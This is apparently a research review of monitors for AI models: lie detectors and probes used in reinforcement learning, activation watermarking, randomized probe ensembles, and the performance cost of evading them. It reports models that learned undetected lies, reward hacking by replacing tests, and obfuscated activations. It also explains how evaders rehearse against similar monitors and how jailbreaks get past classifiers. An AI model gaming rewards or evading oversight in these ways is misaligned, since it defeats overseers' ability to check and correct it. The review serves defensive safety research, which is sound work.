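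A simple calculation shows that the deceptive GRPO models had learned something about the detector. If a model cannot tell which lies the detector will catch, and the detector has recall r, a lie is worth on average

2 · (1 − r) − 1 · r = 2 − 3r

At a recall of 57%, the expected reward for lying is 0.29, much less than the 1 for telling the truth. Lying should have the higher expected reward only when recall is below one third. The model that lied 93% of the time must therefore have found lies that the detector was especially likely to miss. GRPO lets a model search for such lies, whereas DPO does not.

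When the detector's recall was about 70%, raising the KL coefficient reduced deception towards zero. At about 90%, the coefficient mattered much less, probably because there were too few undetected lies for the reward model to learn what they had in common. This protection may weaken as reward models improve. When Cundy and Gleave used a more capable reward model, the detector needed a recall of about 75% to produce honest models, up from about 60%.

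The detector caught about 68% of lies at a 0.1% false-positive rate and 91% at 1%, but catching more than 99% required a false-positive rate above 10%. False alarms did little harm to training because a careful labeller reviewed every flagged answer and did not penalize the honest ones. In a preliminary test without this review, deception seemed to rise again when the detector caught more than 90% of lies, possibly because false alarms gave the reward model extra information about what the detector responds to.

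Cundy and Gleave recommend detector recall above 90% and strong KL regularization. But they doubt that developers of frontier reasoning models could use such a strong KL penalty, because current training methods use smaller and smaller ones. Their dataset also has no measure of task success, so they can't measure how much the penalty would reduce task performance. Larger models might be easier to monitor, since the detector's AUROC rose from 0.981 on a 1-billion-parameter model to 0.995 on a 70-billion-parameter one. But larger models may also need fewer examples to learn which lies the detector misses.

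### Evidence that a penalty can shift activations

The detector in that experiment read the original model's activations, so the model in training could change its score only through the text it wrote. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, applied probes to the model in training, so changes in its activations could also affect the score. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on programming problems with a loophole that let it replace the tests. They ran each set-up ten times and, in the main experiment, penalized answers flagged by a probe set to a 5% false-positive rate. The probe was trained on data about other kinds of misbehaviour.

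Most runs still ended in reward hacking, and the models became slightly worse than before training at solving the problems honestly. The models first evaded the probe by hacking with text that it would also have missed in the original model. Their activations shifted only after hacking was already common, and the same text then scored an average of 0.24 lower in the trained model than in the original, on the probe's scale from 0 to 1.

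Wong and colleagues conclude, contrary to *The Obfuscation Atlas*, that an ordinary reward penalty is enough to produce obfuscated activations. Their best evidence comes from screening, a variant in which the developer discards flagged answers instead of penalizing them. Some screened models also learned to hack, but their activations did not drift, so learning to hack cannot explain all the drift in the penalized runs. Heavier penalties were associated with more drift, but the correlation was weak (−0.24), so penalty strength accounts for only about 6% of the variation in drift between runs.

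This does not refute the mathematical argument, which concerns only the direct push. The two environments may also differ in how hard it is to earn reward honestly. Qwen3-4B could initially solve only 20% of the programming problems, and all unmonitored runs on them ended in hacking. When Wong and colleagues used easier problems, of which the model could initially solve 49%, 60% of unmonitored runs ended in hacking. The Aether review, written four months earlier, had suggested that penalties might push harder on activations when honest solutions are scarce. It cited an experiment by Gupta and Jenner, who rewarded a model for the same behaviour that the probe was meant to detect. About 30% of the evasion in that experiment persisted when the original and trained models processed identical text, which suggests that the activations had changed.

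The probe's training data also made a large difference. *Steering RL Training* (Wong et al., 2025), an earlier study of the same loophole, found that a penalty from a linear probe trained on examples of the hack kept reward hacking at 0% in all three runs, compared with 79% without any intervention. The 2026 study trained a similar probe on hacks from three unmonitored runs, and it suppressed hacking both in repeats of those runs and in seven new ones. But in the new runs, the activations drifted by −0.32, at least as much as with the general probe. Even a model that doesn't hack can therefore learn to lower a probe's score, and a developer who looked only at its behaviour would not know that the probe had become less reliable.

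Raising the penalty reduced hacking but could damage the model. When the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and had twice the normal weight, the model collapsed into giving only wrong answers in 40% of runs. Screening avoided drift, but in the earlier study it let hacking through more often than a penalty did. Wong and colleagues emphasize that nothing they tried eliminated reward hacking without some loss of performance. Honest models lost no performance in FAR.AI's coding environment, but that result may not carry over to harder tasks.

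They also found that a monitor's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will work. They simulated monitors by randomly flipping correct labels until 90% or 70% remained right. These did as well as or better than real probes and language-model judges of equal or higher accuracy, because a model cannot learn to exploit random errors. With the 90% monitor, honesty earns more reward on average. A successful hack earns 3.5 and loses 3 whenever the monitor catches it, for an average of 0.8. An honest attempt averages about 1.25, even though it succeeds only 35% of the time and sometimes triggers a false alarm. These averages no longer hold for a real monitor with the same accuracy once the model learns which cases the monitor gets wrong. On a biography-writing task, for instance, a probe caught 68% of the hallucinations in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged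 during reinforcement learning.

A developer can prevent drift from affecting the reward by running the probe on a frozen copy of the original model. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, did this to reduce false claims by Gemma-3-12B. Their complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations and kept its scores on standard benchmarks. Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the model hallucinating less without help, and the rest came from a monitor that flagged doubtful claims so that the model could retract or correct them. A frozen copy does not protect against obfuscated policies, because the probe gives their text a low score in any copy. Prasad and colleagues therefore also made the reward depend on whether another model judged the answer clear and relevant.

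### The dispute over training on internals

In March 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training on a model's internal states "the most forbidden technique", in a passage that Byrnes quotes. Mowshowitz argued that developers may train on a model's final output, but never on the method that produced it or on any technique they use to analyse that method. Developers rely on that analysis to detect misbehaviour, and training on it teaches the model to defeat it. Byrnes considers this right for language models, unless interpretability tools become good enough to detect every harmful thought.

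Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied to this view in February 2026, in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. Nanda argued that all training optimizes an imperfect proxy for what developers want, and that there is no reason in principle to accept behaviour as a proxy but reject internal states. Using internals might also make some goals easier to specify, such as behaving well for the right reasons. Nanda accepted that the strongest concern is losing interpretability as an independent test, and argued that researchers should find out when the technique works, without claiming that developers should use it on frontier models.

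The experiments support Mowshowitz's prediction that models can learn to defeat a technique used in training. Models did so less consistently than a blanket ban on such training would imply, since high recall and strong penalties produced honest models in two of the studies. The evidence is weaker for the further prediction that developers will rapidly lose the ability to tell what a model is doing. A new probe still recognized hardcoding perfectly, and many of the lies that got past Cundy and Gleave's detector still scored well above honest answers. A lower threshold would have caught those lies but caused more false alarms.

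Nanda thought much depended on unanswered questions, including how much harder a probe is to break when the training algorithm cannot differentiate through it. Nanda's later study with Wong and Engels shows that preventing differentiation does not fully protect the probe. Nanda also suggested that training should work if the desired behaviour is an easier way to earn reward than breaking the probe, and the results with easier programming problems are consistent with this. Another worry was that regularly retraining a probe would produce models that no probe could read. The fine-tuning experiments with updated probes did not show this, but they lasted at most 50 steps.

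Experiments of this kind cannot settle who should bear the burden of proof. One commenter on Nanda's post predicted that AI companies would adopt any technique that seemed to stop reward hacking unless someone had shown that it caused obfuscation. Nanda replied that such demonstrations would be easy to produce, but they would also have to show that the damaged monitor had been useful.

Both sides want developers to keep some independent way of checking the model. The Aether review would allow training on internals on roughly that condition. It argues that the condition is easier to meet with probes than with monitors of written reasoning, because a developer can hold out probes that use other layers or training data. But when Wong and colleagues trained models against one language-model judge, its accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three held-out judges from other developers also fell,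 by 30% to 34%.

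## Secret keys and randomization: activation watermarking

The held-out judges in Wong and colleagues' experiments probably became less accurate because they shared weaknesses with the judge the model had trained against. Anyone who can build a monitor similar to the provider's can exploit the same kind of resemblance by using it to practice evading the provider's monitor in private, where the provider sees none of the failed attempts.

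Even a very accurate monitor has this weakness if it always gives the same verdict on the same input. Fisher, Shahar and Resheff (2024), in *Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection*, consider a detector that catches 99.9% of attacks. Someone who tries 3,000 attacks on an exact copy of it can expect about three to pass, and those will also pass the real detector.

Keeping a probe's weights private offers limited protection, because anyone who trains a probe on a similar model with similar labelled examples will get a similar one. In *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) let an evader practise evading one probe, then tested the results on an independently trained probe, which missed 93% of the harmful answers at a 1% false-positive rate. They propose a monitor that depends on a random secret instead.

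### Secret keys and secret methods

The idea comes from Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule from cryptography that also underlies adaptive evaluation. Under the strict definition in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), a system's security must rest only on the choice of its keys, and its designers should treat everything else as public. Kerckhoffs published the principle in 1883 as one of six rules for military ciphers, another of which requires keys to be easy to change. Petitcolas adds that every secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few of them.

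A monitoring method is hard to keep secret because many employees need to know it and companies often publish their methods. If only the key is secret, a provider can respond to a leak by generating a new key instead of designing a new method.

A key has to be unpredictable even to someone who knows everything else about the system. An ordinary probe's weights are secret but make a poor key, because an evader can approximate them without stealing them.

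### How activation watermarking works

A watermark is a hidden signal that only the holder of a key can reliably detect. Some AI companies put watermarks in text to show that a model wrote it. Aremu and colleagues put one in the model's activations, where it marks harmful answers:

1. The provider picks a secret key and uses it to generate a random direction w at a chosen layer. The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model whose activations have 3,584 numbers, so w has 3,584 numbers too.
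2. The provider collects harmful and harmless answers. A guard model, which is a language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, marks where the harmful content begins in each harmful answer.
3. The provider fine-tunes the model so that its activations point towards w in harmful answers and away from w in harmless ones.
4. When the model answers a user, the provider measures how closely the activations align with w, and the monitor raises an alarm if the alignment exceeds a threshold.

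The measure of alignment at token t is the cosine similarity between the activation h_t and the secret direction:

c_t = (h_t · w) / (|h_t| · |w|)

where the vertical bars stand for a vector's length. For a harmful answer, fine-tuning minimizes

L = Σ (KL_t − λ · a_t · c_t)

and for a harmless one

L = Σ (KL_t + λ · a_t · c_t)

KL_t is the KL penalty at token t, measured against a frozen copy of the original model. In harmful answers, the sum starts where the harmful content begins. The weight a_t rises steadily from 0 at the start of the sum to 1 at the last token, because harmful answers usually become more explicit as they go on.

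The constant λ sets how heavily training weights a stronger watermark against changes to the model's output. Aremu and colleagues got their best results with λ at about 5. At that value, raising c_t by 0.1 at the last token of a harmful answer lowers the watermark term of the loss by 0.5, so the total loss falls if the KL penalty rises by less than 0.5.

To score a new answer, the monitor takes a weighted average of c_t over all its tokens, again with more weight on later ones. For a three-token answer with similarities of 0, 0.1 and 0.4, the weights would be 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the score would be 0.23 instead of the plain average of 0.17. The provider sets the threshold once for each key, using harmless answers kept out of training. As with an ordinary probe, scoring takes very little compute.

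The resulting monitor is close to a linear probe, except that the provider picks the direction first and then changes the model to fit it. Obfuscated adversarial training also changes the model to fit a fixed probe, but that probe's direction is learned from examples, so someone else could learn it too.

### Why one key says little about another

An evader who knows the procedure can generate a key, watermark a copy of the base model and practice against that copy. This practice helps only if learning to evade one key makes it easier to evade another.

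Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles. To see why, scale both to length 1 and let the first lie along one axis of the space. Their cosine similarity is then the second direction's coordinate on that axis. The squares of the second direction's d coordinates add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/d. A typical coordinate is therefore about 1/√d in size. In three dimensions this is 0.58, but in 3,584 dimensions it is

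1/√3584 ≈ 0.017

The chance that two keys have a cosine similarity above 0.1 or below -0.1 is about two in a billion. The toxicity probes that Wehner and Fritz trained on separate data had an average similarity of 0.25.

This also lets a provider use several directions at once. Aremu and colleagues made a model memorize secrets about 20 fictional people and gave each person a separate direction. When the model revealed a secret, the direction with the highest score identified the right person 80% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. With thresholds that flagged one in 10,000 other exchanges, the monitor caught 80% of disclosures on average. That false-positive rate is uncertain because it is based on about one false alarm per person in 11,900 such exchanges.

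Two keyed monitors may still miss the same answers even if their directions are at right angles. The model has to recognize an answer as harmful, in some sense, before it can push its activations towards any key. If it doesn't, the watermark may be weak whatever the key is.

### Results against evaders without the key

Aremu and colleagues compared their monitor with two guard models, LlamaGuard and Qwen3Guard, and with an ordinary probe trained on the same data and layers. They tested four standard attacks that were not adapted to the monitor. They then repeated one of these, an automated search, with an evader who had practiced against a similar monitor, which for the watermark meant one with a different key. The table shows the share of harmful answers each monitor missed at a 1% false-positive rate.

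| Monitor | Reads | Four attacks, no rehearsal | Automated search, no rehearsal | Automated search, with rehearsal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | Text | 64–90% | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard | Text | 39–88% | 88% | 79% |
| Ordinary probe | Activations | 33–86% | 75% | 93% |
| Activation watermark | Activations | 34–68% | 68% | 37% |

After rehearsal, the watermark missed 37% of harmful answers, less than half as many as any monitor without a key. The 37% is an average over pairs of different keys, with rates ranging from 24% to 59%. Keeping the key secret clearly matters, since by design every rehearsed attack evaded the key it was tuned against.

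But the evader did worse with rehearsal than without it, since the same search without rehearsal went undetected 68% of the time. Aremu and colleagues explain the fall by saying that evading one random key does not carry over to another. That would explain why rehearsal doesn't help, but not why it makes evasion less successful. Rehearsal also made the search slightly less successful against both guard models, so the extra requirement may make good attacks harder to find.

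An evader who knew the method could try both versions of the search on a few keys they generated themselves, then use the version that worked better. For this search, 68% is therefore a more cautious estimate of the watermark's miss rate than 37%. The other monitors' worst-case miss rates are 88% to 93%. The watermark still does best, but by about 20 percentage points instead of more than 40.

Aremu and colleagues also tested an evader who had practiced against four keys at once. Of 1,000 candidates, 16 produced harmful answers that passed all four keys, and 6 of those 16 also passed a fifth key that the evader had not seen. If misses were independent across keys, a 37% miss rate per key would let about 19 in 1,000 (0.37⁴) pass all four, which is close to the 16 observed.

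Six out of 16 is 37.5%, so passing four keys did not seem to make an answer more likely to pass a fifth. This somewhat conflicts with the paper's explanation that attacks carry over because some answers activate any watermark only weakly. Such answers should be more common among those that have passed four keys. But with only 16 cases, the 95% confidence interval is 18% to 61%, so a moderate increase is still possible.

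The paper also gives the end-to-end success rate as 6 in 1,000, which makes the monitor look stronger than it is. The evader can privately discard the 984 candidates that failed, so the provider would face only the 16 that passed and would miss 6 of them, more than a third.

In another test, the evader used a different base model, Mistral-7B, with its own key. Without a monitor, 12% to 32% of the resulting attacks drew a harmful answer from Qwen2.5-7B. With the watermark, 0.2% to 13% drew a harmful answer that went undetected. Dividing the second rate by the first for each kind of attack suggests that the monitor missed 2% to 55% of the harmful answers.

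The method's robustness is hard to give as one figure because the outcomes vary. The ordinary probe did better on one of the four attacks, missing 33% of harmful answers while the watermark missed 46%. The watermark's AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.96 on all four attacks, but it missed at least a third of the harmful answers each time because many of their scores overlapped with those of the highest-scoring harmless answers.

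The tests were also small. Each comparison between keys used 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, but Gao's formula requires 299 harmless ones for a 1% false-positive rate. Another language model judged which answers were harmful, and a guard model labeled the training data, so the watermark may miss harmful content that those models miss. Aremu and colleagues also watermarked a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and models from two other families, with similar AUROCs, but did not test those against evaders who rehearsed.

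### The price in model performance

Unlike an ordinary probe, a watermark changes the model, and it does so for every user, including the great majority who never ask for anything harmful. Aremu and colleagues measured the effect on seven benchmarks, averaging the watermarked model's scores over ten random seeds.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Original model | Watermarked model | Change in points |
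|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Reasoning | 53.7% | 53.8% | +0.1 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 76.5% | 75.1% | −1.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge | 43.0% | 42.7% | −0.3 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | 64.8% | 64.2% | −0.6 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 76.6% | 74.9% | −1.7 |
| MATH-Hard | Competition mathematics | 49.6% | 48.3% | −1.3 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 82.3% | 80.1% | −2.2 |

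The average loss is about 1.1 points, with the largest losses in programming and mathematics. The programming loss is probably real, since scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, which leaves the average across seeds uncertain by only about 0.4. Aremu and colleagues leave it to providers to decide whether a loss of about two points is acceptable, and caution that public benchmarks may not capture everything that millions of users would notice.

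The losses also depend on the training settings. In a comparison of 72 configurations, higher learning rates moved the model's outputs further from the original model's and lowered its benchmark scores. The larger Qwen model scored 82% on IFEval with or without the watermark, but the paper reports no other benchmark results for that model.

Kerckhoffs wanted keys that were easy to change, but this one is only moderately easy to replace because the provider has to fine-tune the model again. Fine-tuning took about four hours on a single GPU for Qwen2.5-7B. A frontier model would need far more compute, and the provider would have to repeat its safety and performance tests on the changed model.

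### Who could learn the key

In the tests, the evader never sees the monitor's verdicts. That is realistic if the provider silently records alarms and investigates later, but not if it blocks flagged answers, as Anthropic's system does, because users can learn something about the monitor from each refusal. Aremu and colleagues make no claim about evaders who can query the detector. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret in a defence only if an adversary cannot extract it through such queries, so the watermark has yet to meet their condition for any service that blocks answers. Silent monitoring avoids this problem, but the user still receives the harmful answer.

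The key may also be at risk if someone obtains the watermarked weights, which must carry information about w because they push harmful activations towards it. The tested evader has the original model and can query the watermarked one, but does not have the watermarked weights.

An earlier defence for image classifiers gives some reason for concern. In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019) trained deliberate weaknesses called trapdoors into a classifier, so that attackers would find these first. A secret detector compared each image's activations with the trapdoors' using cosine similarity. It caught at least 94% of attempts with each of six standard attacks at a 5% false-positive rate, and the classifier lost at most 1.04 percentage points of accuracy.

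In these tests, the evader had the classifier's weights but not the detector. Nicholas Carlini, the lead author of the guidance on adaptive evaluation, then developed two stronger attacks that broke the basic version of the defence. Adding trapdoors and randomly changing which neurons the detector read helped only partly in preliminary tests. The same attacks might not work on an activation watermark, because its random direction, unlike a trapdoor, isn't meant to attract attacks. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of relying on a secret stored in the model's own weights.

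The monitored model always runs on those weights, but this does not give it usable access to the key, because a model cannot normally inspect its weights and nobody tells it which direction the monitor reads. It might still be able to weaken the watermark without identifying it. The activation control that Kowalski and colleagues found makes this conceivable, but they tested familiar concepts, not a meaningless random direction. Aremu and colleagues designed their tests around users who want forbidden help, so their results provide no direct evidence about a model that tries to avoid detection.

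Secrecy gives even less protection if a developer uses the watermark's score in training, because the training algorithm then receives feedback directly from the real key. Later training for other purposes could also weaken the watermark, since ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning have both made probes less accurate. A provider would have to check the watermark after every update and perhaps train it in again.

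### Random choice among ordinary probes

A provider could keep the secret outside the model by training many ordinary probes and choosing one at random for each request. This would not change the model, so it would not affect benchmark scores, and the weights would contain no information about which probe was chosen.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out when such a choice helps. Their theory concerns classifiers under attack, but it makes no assumptions about how the classifiers work, so it should also apply to monitors. Suppose that an evader who knows both of two monitors can evade the first in a share m₁ of cases and the second in a share m₂. Let s be the share of cases in which the evader could evade either monitor, but no single attempt evades both. If the provider chooses between them with equal probability,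 the overall miss rate is

m = ½ · (m₁ + m₂ − s)

This is lower than the miss rate of the better monitor only if s is greater than the difference between m₁ and m₂. For example, if an evader can evade each monitor in 90% of cases and s is 60%, random choice reduces the miss rate to 60%. If s is only 10%, the miss rate is 85%. With n monitors, each with miss rate m, the lowest possible miss rate is m/n, and only if no attempt evades two of them.

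Attacks that fool one classifier often fool others. Dbouk and Shanbhag trained five small image classifiers to complement one another and chose among them at random. Under attack, the error rate fell from 58% with a single classifier to 53%. Five equally weak classifiers with no shared failures could have reached 12%. An earlier design of this kind did worse, and two research groups broke it. The probe results from Aremu and colleagues suggest a similar problem for language models. If 93% of the answers that evade one ordinary probe also evade another, choosing among such probes at random will achieve little.

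Probes might fail in less similar ways if each read different activations. In *RAID*, Eniser, Christakis and Wüstholz (2020) built 32 detectors for attacks on image classifiers. Each detector read a random selection of neurons, and the system picked one detector at random for each image. Its AUROC was within 0.01 of a single detector's. They argue that tailoring an attack to all 32 detectors is infeasible, but they call the added robustness a theoretical benefit and did not test it.

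Fisher and colleagues went further by using detectors that each average the activations of just 50 neurons. The system combines the results of 20 detectors. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught between 94% and 99% of attacks on two image classifiers. The attacks were fixed and not designed to evade the detectors. The proposed protection relies on selecting detectors at random, but the test used the best 20 of 100,000 candidates, so it did not show how well a random selection would work.

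Probes need so little compute that a provider could also run the whole pool on every request. Dbouk and Shanbhag favored random choice largely because it avoids running every classifier. With four classifiers, it was almost exactly as robust as an ensemble that combined all four and used a quarter of the compute, but that saving hardly matters for probes.

One advantage of choosing a new probe for each request, rather than keeping a fixed secret, is that an attacker cannot safely reuse an evasion. Suppose an evasion works against 37% of the possible monitors. Against one fixed monitor, it has a 37% chance of working on all five of five uses. If the provider draws a new monitor for each request, that chance falls to 0.37⁵, or 0.7%. For ordinary probes that share 93% of their misses, the same calculation gives 70%. Retraining a probe every week on similar data would have the same problem, because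 most evasions that worked on the old probe would probably work on the new one.

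## What evasion costs in task performance

None of these defences stops every evasion, but a successful evasion may do less harm if the model has to perform worse to stay hidden. This loss in performance is called the capability cost of evasion, or the obfuscation tax. It is separate from the drop of a point or two in benchmark scores caused by activation watermarking, which the defender accepts whether or not anyone tries to evade.

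### Why hiding might make a model worse

If a task depends on some piece of information, the model's later layers need access to it, so a probe may be able to detect it too. If the model removed that information completely from one layer, at every token, no later layer could use it, and the model's answer could no longer depend on it.

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a lower limit on the resulting loss. Their subject is fairness, where a program has to make yes-or-no predictions that are independent of a person's group, but the proof works for any attribute with two values. If the predictions are independent of the attribute, then

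error rate in group 1 + error rate in group 2 ≥ |r₁ − r₂|

where r₁ and r₂ are the shares of each group for which the right answer is "yes".

Suppose the right answer is "yes" in 80% of the cases where some concept is present and in 20% of the cases where it is absent. A model that cannot use the concept says "yes" at the same rate q in both groups. Its error rate is at least |0.8 − q| in the first group and |0.2 − q| in the second, and these add up to at least 0.6 for any q. The model must therefore be wrong at least 30% of the time in one of the groups. If the concept is unrelated to the right answer, "yes" is right equally often in both groups, so this minimum error rate falls to zero and the model could hide the concept without losing accuracy.

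The cost should therefore depend on how much the hidden information overlaps with what the task needs. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about removing a concept from activations. It proves that, under ideal conditions, a method can remove a concept completely and keep all other information, provided the two are independent. If they overlap, no method can do both perfectly. In the paper's simulation, a small overlap caused a correspondingly small loss.

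### Why it might cost nothing

A model can usually evade a monitor without removing any information from its activations. It only has to bring the monitor's score below the threshold, and many different activations may lead to the same answer.

In an invented example, an activation consists of two numbers, h = (3, 1). A probe adds them and raises an alarm if the total is above 0, while the later layers use only the first number. Changing the activation to (3, −4) lowers the probe's score from 4 to −1 but leaves the first number at 3, so the model evades the probe without losing task performance. If the probe also used only the first number, any change that lowered its score would also change the input to the later layers.

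A second probe can catch this evasion. Suppose it subtracts the second number from the first and also raises an alarm above 0. It gives (3, −4) a score of 7, which raises the alarm. To pass both probes, the activation must satisfy x + y ≤ 0 and x − y ≤ 0, which together require x ≤ 0. The evader now has to change x, the number that the later layers need, although neither probe alone would have forced it to.

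Real activations contain thousands of numbers, so a few linear probes leave most of the space unconstrained. Bailey and colleagues kept finding new evasions for more than 70 rounds, which suggests that a lot of this space is usable. But a model can't set each number freely, because earlier layers produce every activation, so we can't tell from the geometry alone how much room a model has to evade the probes while doing a hard task.

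### Erasing a concept outright

Research on concept erasure gives an independent check on the argument that hiding information hurts task performance. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) developed a way to remove a concept from activations so that no linear classifier can detect it. They proved that this happens exactly when every class has the same average activation. For part of speech, for example, the average activation for nouns has to equal the average for verbs and for every other class. Their method achieves this with the smallest possible change to the activations, measured by mean squared distance.

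They erased part-of-speech information at every layer of seven language models and measured how well the models still predicted text. The table gives the loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen dimensions. The last column is for a baseline that predicts using only how common each token is.

| Model | Unchanged | Random erasure | Part of speech erased | Token frequency only |
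|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

With the concept erased, LLaMA 7B lost 47% of its advantage over the token-frequency baseline, and LLaMA 30B lost 59%. Three of the four Pythia models did worse than the baseline. Random erasure did almost no harm, so the damage came from losing this specific concept.

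The increase in loss also depended on the erasure method. An older, less careful method of erasing the same part-of-speech information raised LLaMA 7B's loss by 2.55 bits instead of 1.04. Using only that method would have overestimated how much the model relies on part of speech by a factor of about two and a half.

Erasing information about part of speech is close to a worst case, because part of speech matters for nearly every word a model writes. But when Belrose and colleagues erased gender information from the last layer of BERT, an older language model, the accuracy of a classifier that used the activations to predict people's professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

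Monitors can be nonlinear, and it is harder to hide a concept from nonlinear monitors as well as linear ones. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) removed gender information from activations step by step until nonlinear classifiers could do little better than guess, and tracked how much information about profession remained. More remained in Llama 3.2 1B and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model than in BERT. The loss on the DeepSeek model was mild when the method was given the task to protect. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the loss reflects how a particular model encodes gender and profession together, and not necessarily a link between them in the world.

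On this evidence, more capable models might lose less performance when they hide a concept, but the larger LLaMA models lost more than the smaller ones. The most likely explanation is that gender is incidental to most professions, so a model with tidier activations can separate the two, while a better language model probably makes more use of grammar. All these models are small or old, so it isn't safe to assume that either trend holds for current ones.

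Erasure also demands much more than evasion. It removes a concept from the model's activations on all text, even harmless text, whereas a model evading a monitor only has to lower the monitor's score when it misbehaves. Belrose and colleagues also erased the concept without letting the model adapt. They did not settle whether a model trained under such a constraint would learn to encode the concept nonlinearly, and they call for tests on concepts much narrower than part of speech.

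Lyons Keenan and colleagues give direct evidence that a model can evade probes without erasing the information they detect. At a 1% false-positive rate, the original probes caught 4% of cases after the model had learned to evade them. New probes trained on the model's evasive activations caught 98.6%, but a defender would need confirmed examples of evasion to train such probes.

### What evading models lost

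The main evidence that evasion reduces task performance comes from Bailey and colleagues, who found that a model wrote less accurate SQL code when it evaded their monitors. In *Neural Chameleons* (2025), by contrast, models fine-tuned to evade probes kept their performance on standard benchmarks. Lyons Keenan and colleagues ran benchmarks while their model was evading detection and found no measurable loss, with changes of −1.4 ± 2.1 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and +1.7 ± 1.6 points on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

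The MMLU result is still consistent with a loss of about three points, but not with the collapse that erasing part of speech caused. It is fairly good evidence that evasion can have little effect on performance in some tasks, though the SQL result is evidence that it reduces performance in others.

### The cost of getting past text classifiers

Many more measurements exist for attacks on text classifiers and on models' own refusals. People often cite these as evidence that evasion reduces task performance, but they concern a different kind of evasion.

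The best-known figures come from Anthropic, where Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They asked the questions normally and with the text disguised by each of two attacks. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other.

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions with four options each, so guessing scores 25%, as *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes. A fall to 25% would mean that the model had lost everything it knew, so a fairer measure of the loss is

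share of ability lost = (a₀ − a₁) / (a₀ − g)

where a₀ is the normal accuracy, a₁ is the accuracy under attack and g is the score from guessing. For the more damaging attack this gives (74.2 − 32.3) / (74.2 − 25), or about 85%. For the other it gives about 51%. With only 198 questions, the 95% confidence interval around 32.3% runs from about 26% to 39%, so the model may have been doing little better than guessing.

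These attacks targeted classifiers that read text, and the model did worse because it had to work with disguised text. A probe on the model's activations might still have detected the disguised request easily. A model could also write a plain, accurate answer with activations that a probe scores as harmless. The 85% and 51% figures therefore don't estimate how much capability a model loses by evading an activation monitor.

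Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, named and defined this kind of loss for attacks that get past a model's refusals. They needed questions with known answers that a model would nonetheless refuse, so they made models treat ordinary mathematics and biology questions as forbidden. The tax is the share of the original accuracy that disappears, counting only the attempts in which the model answered:

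tax = (a₀ − a₁) / a₀

Across eight attacks, the tax ranged from about zero to 92%. In one case, it reached 91% on GSM8K for a version of Llama 3.1 that normally scored 93.9%, which would leave an accuracy of about 8%. The highest tax on Claude 3.5 Haiku was 26%. Attacks with equal success rates could have very different taxes.

This formula doesn't subtract the score from guessing, so its results are hard to compare across tests. The same Llama model normally scored 79.2% on the biology questions, which had four options. If an attack had reduced it to guessing, the tax would have been 68%. On open-ended mathematics, where guessing scores almost nothing, a model reduced to guessing would have a tax near 100%.

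Nikolić and colleagues found that the tax was no lower for larger models and no higher for harder questions. A year later, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found roughly the opposite for Anthropic's models. They tested 28 attacks on five biology and science benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy on GPQA Diamond and on a set of multi-step DNA cloning problems. For GPQA Diamond, it also shows the share of above-chance ability lost, calculated as before.

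| Model | GPQA, normal | GPQA, under attack | Ability lost | Cloning, normal | Cloning, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% | 39.1% | 64% | 57.6% | 39.7% |
| Sonnet 4 | 70.2% | 51.4% | 42% | 63.6% | 44.7% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% | 56.6% | 36% | 66.7% | 48.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 83.3% | 68.5% | 25% | 75.8% | 62.7% |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.9% | 70.9% | 25% | 75.8% | 62.7% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 92.4% | 87.3% | 8% | 97.0% | 73.2% |

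On GPQA Diamond, the loss shrinks steadily as models improve. Zhu and colleagues attribute this partly to weaker models failing to read the disguised text at all. The cloning problems are an exception. The best configuration lost 24 points there, more than Haiku 4.5 did, because its normal score had risen faster than its score under attack.

The averages are a poor measure of how much successful evasion reduces performance, because most of the 28 attacks do not get past Anthropic's current classifiers. The most reliable attack got past them on 92% to 100% of a set of 25 harmful prompts and reduced performance by less than 5%. Variants of it that the classifier scored as more harmless did not reduce performance further.

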